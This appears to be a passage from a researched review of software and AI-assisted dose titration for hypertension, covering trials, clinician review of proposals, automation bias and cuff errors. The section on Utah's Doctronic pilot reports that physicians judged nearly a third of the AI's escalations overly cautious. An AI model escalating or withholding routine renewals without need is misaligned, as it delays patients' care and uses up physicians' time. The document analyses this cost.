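Martínez-Ibáñez and colleagues rightly say that these numbers are too small to compare. The hospital stay still deserves attention because only a blood test would catch this kind of harm early.

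### Staff who follow an algorithm

*Development of an entirely remote, non-physician led hypertension management program* (Fisher, Fera and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm the team wrote for its own programme. Patient navigators, who have no clinical licence, can follow it by telephone, and a pharmacist reviews and signs each new prescription. In the pilot, a nurse practitioner and pharmacists made the medication changes themselves, to make sure the algorithm worked and was safe before the navigators took over.

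The programme can change a patient's treatment every two weeks. After each change, she waits a week, then measures her blood pressure for a week and gets the next change if she needs one. Fisher and colleagues argue that the drugs they use reach their peak effect within about a week. Of 130 patients, 105 got their home average below 135/85, in seven weeks on average. Paul Testa says his patients at NYU Langone take six to nine months.

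The published fall in systolic pressure, from 155 to 124, overstates the improvement because the first reading was taken in the clinic and the second at home. When 99 of the patients returned to the clinic about seven months after finishing the programme, their average had fallen from 157 to 139. That is still a large drop, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of it was regression to the mean. The results also don't include a count of side effects.

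Even so, patients in the pilot reached their target in seven weeks with a licensed clinician making every change, so a health system can titrate quickly without giving up clinician review. To do so, it needs someone whose job is to respond within days. The pilot was too small to show whether a hospital could afford to provide this for every patient with hypertension.

At first, some doctors feared losing patients or autonomy, and many wanted to keep making blood pressure decisions themselves. According to Fisher and colleagues, they took part once they saw the results and the lighter workload.

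### Software that works out the dose

With products that sound like automatic dosing, clinicians often still choose the doses but have better information. Closed Loop Medicine, a London company, makes an app that records a patient's blood pressure, doses and side effects every day. *Personalized Antihypertensive Treatment Optimization With Smartphone-Enabled Remote Precision Dosing of Amlodipine* (Collier, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes its use with 205 people whose blood pressure at home averaged at least 135/85. Doctors and nurses chose each dose and phoned the patient at least every two weeks. They used liquid amlodipine so they could change the dose in 1 mg steps, since tablets usually come in 5 and 10 mg.

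Over 14 weeks, systolic pressure fell by 11 mm Hg (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 12). Because the study had no comparison group, this narrow interval describes the change from the start, not the effect of the drug. Of the 128 patients whose pressure first came under control on one of the unusual doses, 45 were taking 1 mg or less a day, at most a fifth of the ordinary starting tablet. Small doses of amlodipine may work better than doctors assume, but some of those patients would probably have improved without the drug.

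The study is more useful on side effects, because patients recorded them every day:

- 137 of the 205 patients had at least one side effect that the researchers thought might be due to treatment. Seven of the 377 events were severe.
- A quarter of the patients had swelling, mostly of the ankles.
- Side effects limited the dose for 59 percent of the patients with final readings. Clinicians reduced the dose for 23 percent and paused the drug for 10 percent.
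- Five serious illnesses occurred, including a heart attack, and the researchers judged all of them unlikely to be related to amlodipine.
- Nobody left the study because of side effects.

Any program that adjusts doses will often have to lower them. A rule designed to raise the dose until blood pressure reached its target would have failed about a quarter of these patients. Amlodipine is one of the easier drugs to automate, since it needs no kidney test.

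CURATE.AI does compute a dose. For a single drug, it assumes that a patient's pressure follows a curve of this form:

pressure = *a* + *b* × dose + *c* × dose²

Three pairs of dose and pressure are enough to fix *a*, *b* and *c* for that patient. The program then looks for the lowest point on the curve within the drug's normal dose range. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is 142 with no amlodipine, 134 on 5 mg and 130 on 10 mg:

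pressure = 142 − 2.0 × dose + 0.08 × dose²

Up to the 10 mg maximum, this curve keeps falling, so the program recommends 10 mg. Now suppose the last reading happens to be 134 instead of 130:

pressure = 142 − 2.4 × dose + 0.16 × dose²

This curve reaches its lowest point at 7.5 mg and then rises, as if the last 2.5 mg increased blood pressure. A difference of 4 mm Hg, well within ordinary daily variation, has changed the recommendation. Because the curve has three unknowns and is fitted to only three readings, it passes through every point exactly, leaving no data to show that one of the readings was off.

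Something similar happened with a real patient. In *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026) ran the system on a 30-year-old man's readings in four ways. When they mixed home and clinic readings, it recommended 7.5 mg of amlodipine at all four visits, and his doctor agreed each time. When they used a single clinic reading of his mean arterial pressure, which combines the systolic and diastolic figures, it recommended 10 mg at three visits and had too little data at the other. The researchers used the recommendation that most of the methods gave.

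Sumner and colleagues hoped to recruit 40 people with hypertension or diabetes, but they enrolled 18 and obtained enough data to dose only three, one with hypertension and two with diabetes. Most patients were stable, so their doses never changed and the program could not draw a dose-response curve. Doctors were also reluctant to change doses more often than usual. For one of the patients with diabetes, the program recommended 36 to 38 units of insulin at each visit, but her doctor kept her on 34 for three visits before prescribing 38. The doctor may have been cautious or slow to act, and one case is not enough to tell which.

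*Artificial intelligence-assisted personalised dose titration for hypertension* (ESC, 2026) has since reported safety and feasibility results from a randomised pilot of CURATE.AI. It was on the programme of the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 30 August 2026. The plan was to treat 45 patients, in three groups, for one month, with doctors free to reject any recommended dose. A trial of that size and design can show whether a larger one is practical, but it can't show that unreviewed dosing is safe. The plan also allowed a new dose about every three days. Amlodipine takes around two weeks to reach its full effect, according to Collier and colleagues, so if it was the drug being adjusted, each reading would partly reflect earlier doses.

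Other projects also keep the clinician in charge. Ireland's Health Research Board is funding an AI system to support doctors' treatment decisions in hypertension, according to *Artificial Intelligence approach to improving blood pressure treatment*. The developers plan to train it on data from SPRINT, a large American trial of blood pressure targets, and then evaluate it. The ADVOCATE programme plans to test more independent agents in randomised comparisons, but for heart failure.

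### A voice assistant for insulin

Software that tells patients directly what dose to take has been trialled in diabetes, but not for blood pressure drugs. In 2023, Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford published a trial of the voice assistant behind UpDoc's insulin product. They randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. For eight weeks, half of the patients reported their glucose readings to the assistant, which told them their next dose under a protocol that a clinician had set. The assistant group reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. The median in the standard-care group was more than 56 days, so at least half of those patients had not reached theirs when the trial ended.

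This is good evidence that people will follow a machine's dose instructions and that removing the wait between steps speeds up titration, but it is weak evidence on safety because only 16 patients used the assistant. It also applies only partly to blood pressure, because insulin dosing gives far more feedback. A patient who measures her glucose every morning produces 56 results in eight weeks, each reflecting the previous day's dose. A blood pressure program that must wait at least four weeks between dose changes would get results for only two doses in that time.

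Glucose readings guide insulin doses and also show the main danger of too much insulin, which is low glucose. Many patients can feel their glucose falling and know to take sugar. Blood pressure readings don't show high potassium, which lisinopril can cause. Insulin doses can also be changed by single units, so a program can correct a mistake by a small amount the next day. Lisinopril doses go up in much larger steps, and the patient stays on each dose for weeks.

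### From trial patients to everyone else

The people in the self-titration trials were unusual. In TASMIN-SR, researchers randomised 555 of 10,746 potentially eligible patients, or about one in 19. TASMINH2 excluded anyone with dementia, blood pressure above 200/100 mmHg, more than two blood pressure drugs or a systolic drop of more than 20 mmHg on standing. GPs could also exclude patients they thought unsuitable. The rest attended a group training session, practised at home for a week and returned for an individual session, and a third if needed. Researchers offered home monitoring alone to anyone they judged unable to manage the plan.

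Software could remove some of these barriers. A patient who cannot follow a colour-coded chart may manage well if an agent tells her what to do. But the trials excluded patients like her, so we could learn little about her safety from their results.

The trials also had a safeguard because patients applied the rule themselves. A patient knew whether she had felt faint, skipped pills or been upset before measuring, and she could decide to wait. In ADAMPA, 42 percent of the patients with a plan made no medication changes in the first year. Many of them must have had good readings, but others probably held back. Software that applied the same rule after every week of high readings would give more people more medicine. It might well lower blood pressure further, but it might also hurt some patients whose own hesitation would have protected them.

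The plans were also short. Patients went back to a doctor after two or three steps at most, and after every step in the Spanish trial. These results are evidence for Level 3 on the PHTI scale with tight limits, but not for a program that runs for years and adds a third and fourth drug on its own.

Few of these trials can separate the effect of the titration rule from that of the other support patients received. Patients in TASMINH2 got a cuff, training, a written target, a reason to think about their blood pressure every month and a plan, while patients in usual care got none of these. TASMINH4 shows that home readings help when a doctor acts on them, but no trial has yet randomised patients to have the same software act alone or wait for approval.

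Such a trial would be feasible. McManus and colleagues calculated that TASMINH2 needed 191 patients per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 mm Hg. Removing approval would probably make a smaller difference than that. The number needed grows with the square of the precision, so for 2 mm Hg it is:

191 × (5/2)² ≈ 1,200 per group

A trial of about 2,400 patients, plus some to replace dropouts, could show whether requiring clinician approval makes blood pressure control much worse. The result would depend largely on how often clinicians act on a program's prompts.

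### Ruling out a rare injury

Showing that a titration rule is safe takes many more patients than showing that it lowers blood pressure. If the rate of serious injury were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no injuries among 3,000 patients would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 percent. Following 3,000 patients without a serious injury would therefore rule out a rate that high with about 95 percent confidence (the 3/*n* rule). Each injury that occurs would raise the number of patients needed.

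| Serious injuries seen | Patients needed to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

A developer would be unwise to plan for the first row, which allows no injuries among 3,000 patients. If the program's true injury rate were 1 in 5,000, well below the limit, there would still be a 45 percent chance of at least one injury, and the trial would fail. With 6,300 patients and up to two injuries allowed, the same program would pass about 87 percent of the time.

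The trials so far come nowhere near this. TASMINH2, TASMIN-SR and ADAMPA together assigned roughly 720 people to plans. Even if none of them had suffered a serious injury, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 240. One Spanish patient did go to hospital with a disturbed salt balance, and one such case among 156 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Patients also made fewer dose changes than the size of the trials suggests. In the two-year follow-up, 76 patients made an average of 2.7 changes each, or about 205 in all.

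These sums also assume that everyone can tell which injuries the software caused. Older people with hypertension faint, fall and develop kidney trouble under ordinary care, so a fair test needs a comparison group. Suppose 1 percent of patients suffer such an injury in a year of usual care. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out one extra injury per 1,000 patients, when the software in fact causes none, each group would need:

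6.18 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 122,000 patients

The 6.18 comes from the chosen levels of confidence and power. If the usual rate were only 1 in 1,000, each group would still need about 12,000 participants.

No company will run a trial of 244,000 people before selling a dosing program, and drug companies don't run trials that large for new pills either. Blood tests give an earlier warning, because a dangerous potassium level is much more common than the injury it can cause. A clinic would need to test about 600 patients after an automatic dose increase, and find no potassium level of 6.0 or above, to rule out a rate as high as 1 in 200.

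## What clinician review catches, misses and costs

A trial comparing the same software with and without clinician approval would directly measure the value of approval. Until someone runs one, the best evidence comes from programmes that sent clinicians prompts about patients' home readings and recorded how the clinicians responded. Programmes with a formal approval step have published less. Fisher and colleagues, for example, do not report how many prescriptions the pharmacist changed or refused in the Boston programme designed for patient navigators.

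### Prompts to carry out an agreed plan

The British HOME BP trial came closest to a queue of proposed drug changes awaiting a clinician's approval. *Home and Online Management and Evaluation of Blood Pressure (HOME BP)* (McManus, Little and colleagues, 2021) randomised 622 people whose pressure was above 140/90 despite treatment. For each patient in the intervention group, a GP or nurse prescriber agreed three possible drug changes in advance. Every month, the patient entered a week of home readings online. If the average was above target two months running, the software emailed the prescriber a prompt to make the next planned change, which the prescriber could refuse.

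After a year, systolic pressure was 3.4 mm Hg lower in the intervention group than with usual care (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 6.1). Patients in the intervention group averaged 1.5 drug increases, compared with 0.9 under usual care. Dizziness and swollen ankles were about equally common in both groups. The programme cost an extra £38 per patient. Software that prompts a clinician can therefore lower blood pressure cheaply while the clinician still decides every change.

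The digital intervention would probably have lowered blood pressure further if clinicians had followed more of its prompts. Morton, Dennison and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing a digital intervention for managing uncontrolled hypertension in Primary Care*, counted 405 prompts to make a planned medication change. Prescribers made 215 of those changes (53 percent) within 28 days, although they had agreed the plans themselves. They may have made some of the other 190 later.

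One nurse practitioner made only 4 of her 24 recommended changes, so she accounts for more than a tenth of all the changes that weren't made. She trusted her own clinic readings more than a home average, and took about six clinic readings each time the software prompted her. Other prescribers wanted another month of home readings, or worried that the patient would become faint. One GP turned down both of his prompts, for a patient whose average was one point above target and who didn't want more medicine.

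Prescribers acted more often when a patient's blood pressure was well above target. They acted less often later in the trial, and less often for patients who had already had several prompts. They may have been tiring of the emails, and may also have reasoned that if two dose increases had failed, a third was unlikely to help.

Taking the clinician out of the decision might not have produced many more changes. Morton and colleagues compare their rate, 53 percent of the changes called for, with 55 percent in an earlier trial in which patients started the changes themselves. In an American trial, physicians made 41 percent. An AI agent would propose every change the rules called for, but patients could still decline, and judging from these figures, many probably would.

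The blood pressure results suggest the same, but less clearly. The 5.4 mm Hg difference in TASMINH2, where patients acted on the plan themselves, was larger than the 3.4 mm Hg difference, but the confidence intervals overlap and TASMINH2 used a lower home target.

### Alerts that come without a plan

For *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients* (2022), Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues reviewed the records behind 552 alerts about 162 patients at a family practice in Philadelphia. Study staff alerted clinicians when at least three of a patient's last ten home readings were above target, or when one was dangerously high. Each alert listed recent readings but did not propose a dose, and the clinicians had no agreed next step.

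The clinicians acted on 343 of the alerts (62 percent), after an average of 3.2 days. They changed the patient's drugs after only 96 (17 percent). More often they asked about missed tablets or arranged an appointment, and sometimes they checked how the patient was using the cuff. After 19 alerts they suggested a drug change, but the patient declined or didn't reply.

The other 209 alerts led to no change in care. Clinicians wrote down a reason for 13 of them. Two physicians who read the records afterwards inferred a likely reason for another 106, such as blood pressure that was close to target or already falling, or a new drug that hadn't had time to work. They found no reason for the remaining 90.

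Many of the 106 look like good decisions, but software with a written margin and a minimum interval between increases could have made them too. Clinicians are partly correcting for the crude rule that sent them the alert, and improving that rule would cost less.

The trial that used these alerts found no significant improvement in blood pressure control. *Remote Blood Pressure Monitoring With Social Support for Patients With Hypertension* offers several possible explanations. The alerts may have overburdened the doctors, who received them directly until a team of nurses took over halfway through. Many doctors also still relied on office visits, which could take weeks or months to schedule. The trial lasted only four months. HOME BP patients had a year, and their prescribers already knew the next step.

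### Prompts during a visit

Doctors have much longer experience with decision support, software that makes a recommendation while they are seeing a patient. The older systems had little effect on blood pressure. *The Role of Decision Support System (DSS) in Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2012 review, pooled trials of computerised systems and found systolic pressure 0.99 mm Hg lower than in the control groups (confidence interval 3.02 lower to 1.04 higher). *Impact of Computerized Decision Support on Blood Pressure Management and Control* (Hicks, Sequist and colleagues, 2008) reported that prompts improved prescribing but not blood pressure control.

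A more forceful design did better. Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, tested it in a network of 15 Boston practices, among 2,026 patients with kidney disease and a systolic pressure above 140. When the doctor opened the patient's chart, an alert recommended a specific drug and dose, with orders for the drug and a blood test already ticked. A doctor who didn't want them had to give a reason or ask for a reminder at the next visit. In the control group, the software recorded when it would have sent an alert but showed the doctor nothing.

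Patients received a recommended action at 49.9 percent of visits with the alert and 34.6 percent without it, so even a pre-ticked order that interrupted the doctor led to a recommended action at only about 15 more visits in 100. After 180 days, systolic pressure had fallen by 14.6 mm Hg in the alert group and 11.7 in the control group, a difference of 2.9. The share of patients below 140/90 did not differ significantly (50.4 percent with the alert and 47.1 percent without it).

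In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) later examined what doctors did with the 1,243 alerts they saw. The doctors overrode 742 of them (59.6 percent) and put off another 182 (14.6 percent) until the next visit. Their most common reasons for overriding were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. When doctors accepted a higher dose of an ACE inhibitor into their list of orders, they signed only 12 percent of those orders from the alert, though some prescribed the drug later by another route.

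A few overrides clearly protected patients. One doctor typed "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that an ACE inhibitor had once made the patient's face or throat swell, a reaction that can block breathing. Other doctors recorded a past anaphylactic reaction or high potassium. The software was supposed to offer a different drug to patients with a recorded ACE inhibitor allergy, so the angioedema was probably missing from the field it checked. Overrides like these are the strongest kind of evidence for clinician review, because the doctor had important information that the program lacked. Samal and colleagues don't report how many of the 742 overrides were of this kind.

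### Telling a good refusal from inertia

A low approval rate could mean that the software proposes bad changes or that clinicians reject good ones. To tell which, someone has to judge the refusals. Morton and colleagues use a checklist from a panel of experts, who accepted six reasons for leaving treatment alone when a patient's pressure is high:

- home readings have not confirmed the high pressure
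- there is real doubt about the readings
- the patient may not be taking the tablets
- something about the patient raises the risk of low pressure
- another medical problem is more urgent
- the patient has difficulty getting treatment

By this standard, a doctor who suspects that one patient's cuff is faulty has a good reason to wait. The nurse practitioner who distrusted home averages in general had no good reason to wait, because the guidelines recommend home readings. Morton and colleagues also call it inertia when a clinician does nothing because the average is only just above target.

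That last judgement seems too harsh on the GP whose patient was one point over. Another drug would have brought very little benefit, and the patient didn't want it. A competent adult is entitled to refuse treatment, but the checklist has no entry for refusal. Such judgements also affect the statistics. The two physicians in the Philadelphia study accepted "close to target" as one of their reasons, so the same decision would count as sound judgement in that study and as inertia in the other.

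A clinic can make refusals easier to judge by asking the reviewer to choose a reason and a review date. Morton and colleagues suggest something similar. A refusal marked "possible missed tablets, phone in two weeks" is a treatment decision, and the clinic can see if nobody makes the call.

### Utah's first five months

The Utah renewal pilot is the best-known case of doctors checking an AI's prescribing decisions one by one. In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, when a physician had to approve every renewal beforehand. Some news reports said the physicians agreed with the AI 91 percent of the time and others said 97 percent, and both figures are correct.

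Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered.

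The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians judged 69 percent of these escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
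| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it right to | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 91 percent figure is the better guide to what a single reviewer would do. The 97 percent figure could only be higher, because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had held back. A second review of the 655 approvals might have found some worth questioning. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the AI, but it also means that a patient's result depended partly on which doctor reviewed the case.

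The physicians worked for Doctronic, whose product they were checking. Utah has since started an independent evaluation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

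The state seems to accept the overcautious escalations. It wrote in its data sheet that "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. That is reasonable for a pilot, but in a large programme, 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests would take up time that physicians need for the other 193 escalations.

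The 91 percent agreement was for renewals, not dose changes. The American and British trials of blood pressure prompts suggest that agreement would be well below that for dose increases.

The reviewers also judged each case using the information the AI had collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy dispensing record can leave out: recent creatinine results, blood pressure trends, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a hospital discharge note that stopped the drug. A physician could not have acted on a discharge note that neither the AI nor the patient had mentioned.

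The memorandum also shows review catching a problem in the list of eligible drugs. The list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it included chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower sodium and potassium. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about diuretics and other drugs, the office proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first chlorthalidone refill. By reading the list once, the board members may have protected more patients than a physician who approved chlorthalidone renewals one at a time.

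### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Experiments in other areas of medicine show how strong it can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

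Explanations may not help clinicians much in spotting an AI's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. Without AI they were right 73 percent of the time. Suggestions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the suggestions came with an explanation of what they were based on.

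Neither experiment involved drug doses, and a potassium of 5.6 is easier to spot than a faint shadow on a scan. But in the Boston trial, which did involve blood pressure drugs, Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed the pre-ticked order by mistake. One patient spotted the problem herself and wrote in to ask why losartan was on her list when she had never taken it. Her doctor replied that it might have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug.

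Clinicians who receive too many prompts stop reading them carefully, or at all, a problem known as alert fatigue. One Boston doctor wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT." (BPA is the record system's name for such an alert.) In Philadelphia, 130 of the 552 alerts got no written response, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had opened them.

The Philadelphia patients were only a small part of each doctor's practice. The 198 people in the monitoring programme generated 552 alerts in 16 weeks, so a doctor with 100 such patients would get about 17 alerts a week. A doctor might manage that with time set aside, but probably not between appointments.

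The danger of clinician fatigue depends on what the software does when nobody responds to a proposed dose change. If the software waits for approval, the patient stays on the old dose when a tired clinician ignores the proposal. If it goes ahead unless someone objects, any mistake in an ignored proposal reaches the patient. Automation bias is a danger in both designs.

These problems get worse when clinicians rush. According to the Utah memorandum, a covering clinician often works through routine refill requests in a queue, with little individual checking of recent blood tests or blood pressure readings. The office acknowledges that there are no precise national data on how carefully clinicians check. But if many clinics already handle refills this way, requiring clinicians to approve every AI proposal could easily create another queue with little checking.

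### When review does more good than harm

Clinician review is worth having on safety grounds if

errors caught × harm per error > harm from waiting + harm from good changes wrongly refused

The comparison below covers 1,000 pending triggers. Most of the inputs are assumptions, because no study has measured them.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 10 in 1,000 | Assumed |
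| Share of those that reviewers stop | Half | Assumed |
| Harmful changes that cause a serious injury if they go ahead | 1 in 20 | Assumed |
| Wait for review | 3.2 days | Average in Lee and colleagues |
| Good changes that reviewers wrongly refuse or ignore | 5 percent | Assumed |
| Time until someone makes those changes | One year | Assumed |
| Harm from a systolic pressure 5 mm Hg too high for a year | 1 event per 1,000 patients | The earlier estimate: 1 percent yearly risk, cut by a tenth |

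The calculations give one cardiovascular event the same weight as one serious drug injury. They also assume that all 1,000 proposals are good when estimating the harm from delay, but this assumption has almost no effect on the result.

Injuries prevented: 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25

Harm from waiting: 1,000 × 3.2/365 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01

Harm from refused changes: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.05

With these inputs, review prevents 0.25 serious injuries and causes 0.06 events per 1,000 proposals, a net benefit of 0.19. The next table shows how the result changes when one input changes at a time.

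| Changed input | Injuries prevented | Harm from waiting | Harm from refused changes | Net benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Three-week wait | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 20 percent of good changes refused | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 47 percent of good changes refused | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| Reviewers stop 1 harmful proposal in 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
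| 2 harmful proposals in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

As in the earlier estimate, waiting hardly matters, because each review would have to take more than ten weeks before the delay alone cancelled the benefit.

Refused changes can determine whether review does more good than harm, and they are the input for which there is some evidence. Review does more harm than good once clinicians wrongly refuse or ignore more than about 24 percent of good changes. In HOME BP, prescribers did not make 47 percent of the planned changes within 28 days. If the share of these with no visible reason was the same as in Philadelphia (90 of 209, or 43 percent), prescribers wrongly left out about 20 percent of planned changes, just below the threshold. A refused step also delays the steps after it. Over a three-step course, this roughly doubles the harm from waiting and refusal and lowers the threshold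 to about 12 percent.

The case against review is weaker than this suggests. Patients would decline some of the changes even if no clinician were involved, so review does not account for all the missing ones. A refusal also need not last a year. If the software proposes the change again and a clinician agrees after three months, the harm falls by three quarters. A clinic that wants to keep clinician approval would therefore gain more from following up on unanswered proposals than from answering the others a day sooner.

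The last two rows of the table show review doing slightly more harm than good. This happens if automation bias is so strong that reviewers stop only one harmful proposal in ten, or if the software makes only two harmful proposals in 1,000. Nobody has published either number for blood pressure software, so nobody can be sure that review is essential or that it is useless.

Reviewing 1,000 proposals at two minutes each also takes about 33 hours of staff time, which costs about $3,300 at an assumed $100 an hour. In the first row, that comes to about $17,500 for each serious event avoided. A hospital stay for a stroke often costs more than that in the United States. If clinicians refuse 20 percent of good changes, the cost per event avoided rises to about $83,000.

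### Reviewing fewer changes

A clinic can also review only the proposals that the software flags as unusual, or let every change go ahead and check a random sample afterwards. The figures below are all assumptions. The rate of harmful proposals is still 10 per 1,000, and clinicians are assumed to recognise more of the problems when they have ten minutes for a case, which is enough time to phone the patient.

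| | Every change | Flagged changes only | 10 percent sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Minutes per case | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Staff time | 33 hours | 33 hours | 3 hours |
| Harmful proposals among them | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Share that reviewers recognise | Half | Three quarters | Half |
| Stopped before the patient takes the dose | 5 | 6 | 0 |

For the same staff time, reviewing only the flagged changes stops slightly more harmful proposals than reviewing every change. It also delays 200 patients instead of 1,000 and gives clinicians fewer chances to refuse a good change. But it no longer stops more harmful proposals if the flags pick up fewer than about seven of the ten.

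The Utah results give a rough idea of how many cases an AI can fail to flag. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI did not escalate 720. The first physician wanted more information on 65 of those, and the second physician still wasn't satisfied about 22. Judging by the company's risk ratings, most of those patients were probably in little danger. Even so, the results show that an AI's judgment of which cases are difficult doesn't match a doctor's.

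Better flags would help. Lee and colleagues recommend alerts that consider trends and recent drug changes instead of a simple threshold. *Dynamic triage in hypertension* proposes scheduling follow-up using home readings and clinicians' rules of thumb. Methods like this could prioritize the patients who most need clinician review, but they work from blood pressure and would not catch high potassium.

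Reviewing a random sample of dose changes afterwards protects almost none of the patients in that batch, because they have already started the new dose. It is useful for finding faults that affect many people. If 1 percent of changes are harmful and reviewers recognise half of the harmful ones they see, they have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. If a faulty update raises the harmful share to 10 percent, the chance is above 99 percent. The clinic could then halt the program while most of the patients still had time for a blood test.

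Accounts of Utah's second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases, but the state said in April that a physician would review every renewal soon after it was issued. The difference matters because a physician who reviews every renewal, even a day late, can still phone any patient who should not have had the drug.

For blood pressure drugs, clinicians could sensibly review flagged dose changes beforehand and a sample of unflagged ones afterwards, using the follow-up blood test as well as the original record. The sample would show how often the flags missed a problem and whether the clinic needed to widen the criteria for flagging.

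The clinic can also test its reviewers. Airport security projects images of weapons into real luggage scans to see whether the staff notice. Similarly, a clinic could add 20 false proposals to the queue every few months, such as a dose increase for an invented patient with a potassium of 5.8, and block them from reaching a pharmacy. If the reviewers approved 15 of the 20, the clinic would learn, before a real patient was hurt, that its reviewers were catching only a quarter of obvious errors.

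## Errors in readings, records and models

Most errors that reach titration software look like normal values. If a cuff reads 5 mm Hg too high, the home average is still plausible, so neither the program nor a reviewing clinician is likely to flag it. An erroneous potassium of 5.8 mmol/L is easier to catch because the number looks wrong.

### The cuff and the arm

A cuff that is too small for the arm gives too high a reading because it needs extra pressure to squeeze the artery shut. *Effects of Cuff Size on the Accuracy of Blood Pressure Readings* (2023) describes a trial in which researchers took the blood pressure of 195 adults in Baltimore with a regular cuff and with one that fitted. Posture also affects the reading. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Commonly Used Arm Positions Can Substantially Overestimate Blood Pressure Readings* (2024) describes a study in which 133 adults had their blood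 pressure taken with the arm on a desk, as guidelines advise, and in two other positions.

| Mistake | Average error in systolic pressure, mm Hg |
|---|---|
| Regular cuff on an arm that needs a small one | 3.6 too low |
| Regular cuff on an arm that needs a large one | 4.8 too high |
| Regular cuff on an arm that needs an extra-large one | 19.5 too high |
| Arm resting on the lap | 3.9 too high |
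| Arm hanging at the side | 6.5 too high |

Several of these errors are about as large as the effect of one dose step, and they may add up. If a patient with a large arm rests it on her lap, her reading could be almost 9 mm Hg too high, though neither trial tested that combination.

Home monitors usually come with a single cuff. *Attention to blood pressure cuff sizes is important* estimates that this cuff is unlikely to fit at least 700,000 Australians and could be the wrong size for up to 9 million. The range is wide because nobody knows which cuff each person has.

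The choice of arm can also change the reading. According to *Higher Arm Versus Lower Arm Systolic Blood Pressure and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, using the arm with the higher reading instead of the lower one moved 12 percent of people across the thresholds for diagnosing hypertension. A patient who switches arms from one month to the next may therefore seem to improve or get worse when their blood pressure has not changed.

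### Monitors that nobody has checked

Ruzicka, Akbari and colleagues (2016), in *How Accurate Are Home Blood Pressure Devices in Use?*, compared 210 patients' own monitors with a mercury gauge at a kidney clinic in Ottawa. A nurse made sure the cuff fitted and the patient sat properly, so the differences came mainly from the devices. Systolic readings were off by 5 mm Hg or more on 30 percent of the monitors, by more than 10 on 8 percent and by more than 20 on 2 percent.

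The monitors read about 1 mm Hg too high on average, because some read high and others low. A company that looked only at averages across all its patients would see almost no error, even though each patient's doses depend on her own monitor. The Ottawa data are from 2011 to 2014, and newer monitors may be more accurate.

Many patients also own a monitor whose model has never passed a validation test, which compares it with a reference method under a standard protocol. *Current status of the use of validated home blood pressure monitoring devices* found that 51.5 percent of 2,731 Korean patients who recorded their readings in an app between 2022 and 2024 had a validated model. Across ten countries, an average of 79 percent of the 100 best-selling devices on Amazon had no evidence of validation, according to *Implications of Inaccurate Blood Pressure Measurement on Hypertension Prevalence*.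 The same paper calculates that if devices read 10 mm Hg too high, about 3.5 million Canadians might get drugs they don't need. Few of the Ottawa monitors were that far off, so this is a worst case.

An individual monitor can drift with age even if its model has been validated. Parati and colleagues prefer upper-arm devices in use for less than four years. Software can look up a monitor's model number, but it can't detect a leaking cuff from the readings alone.

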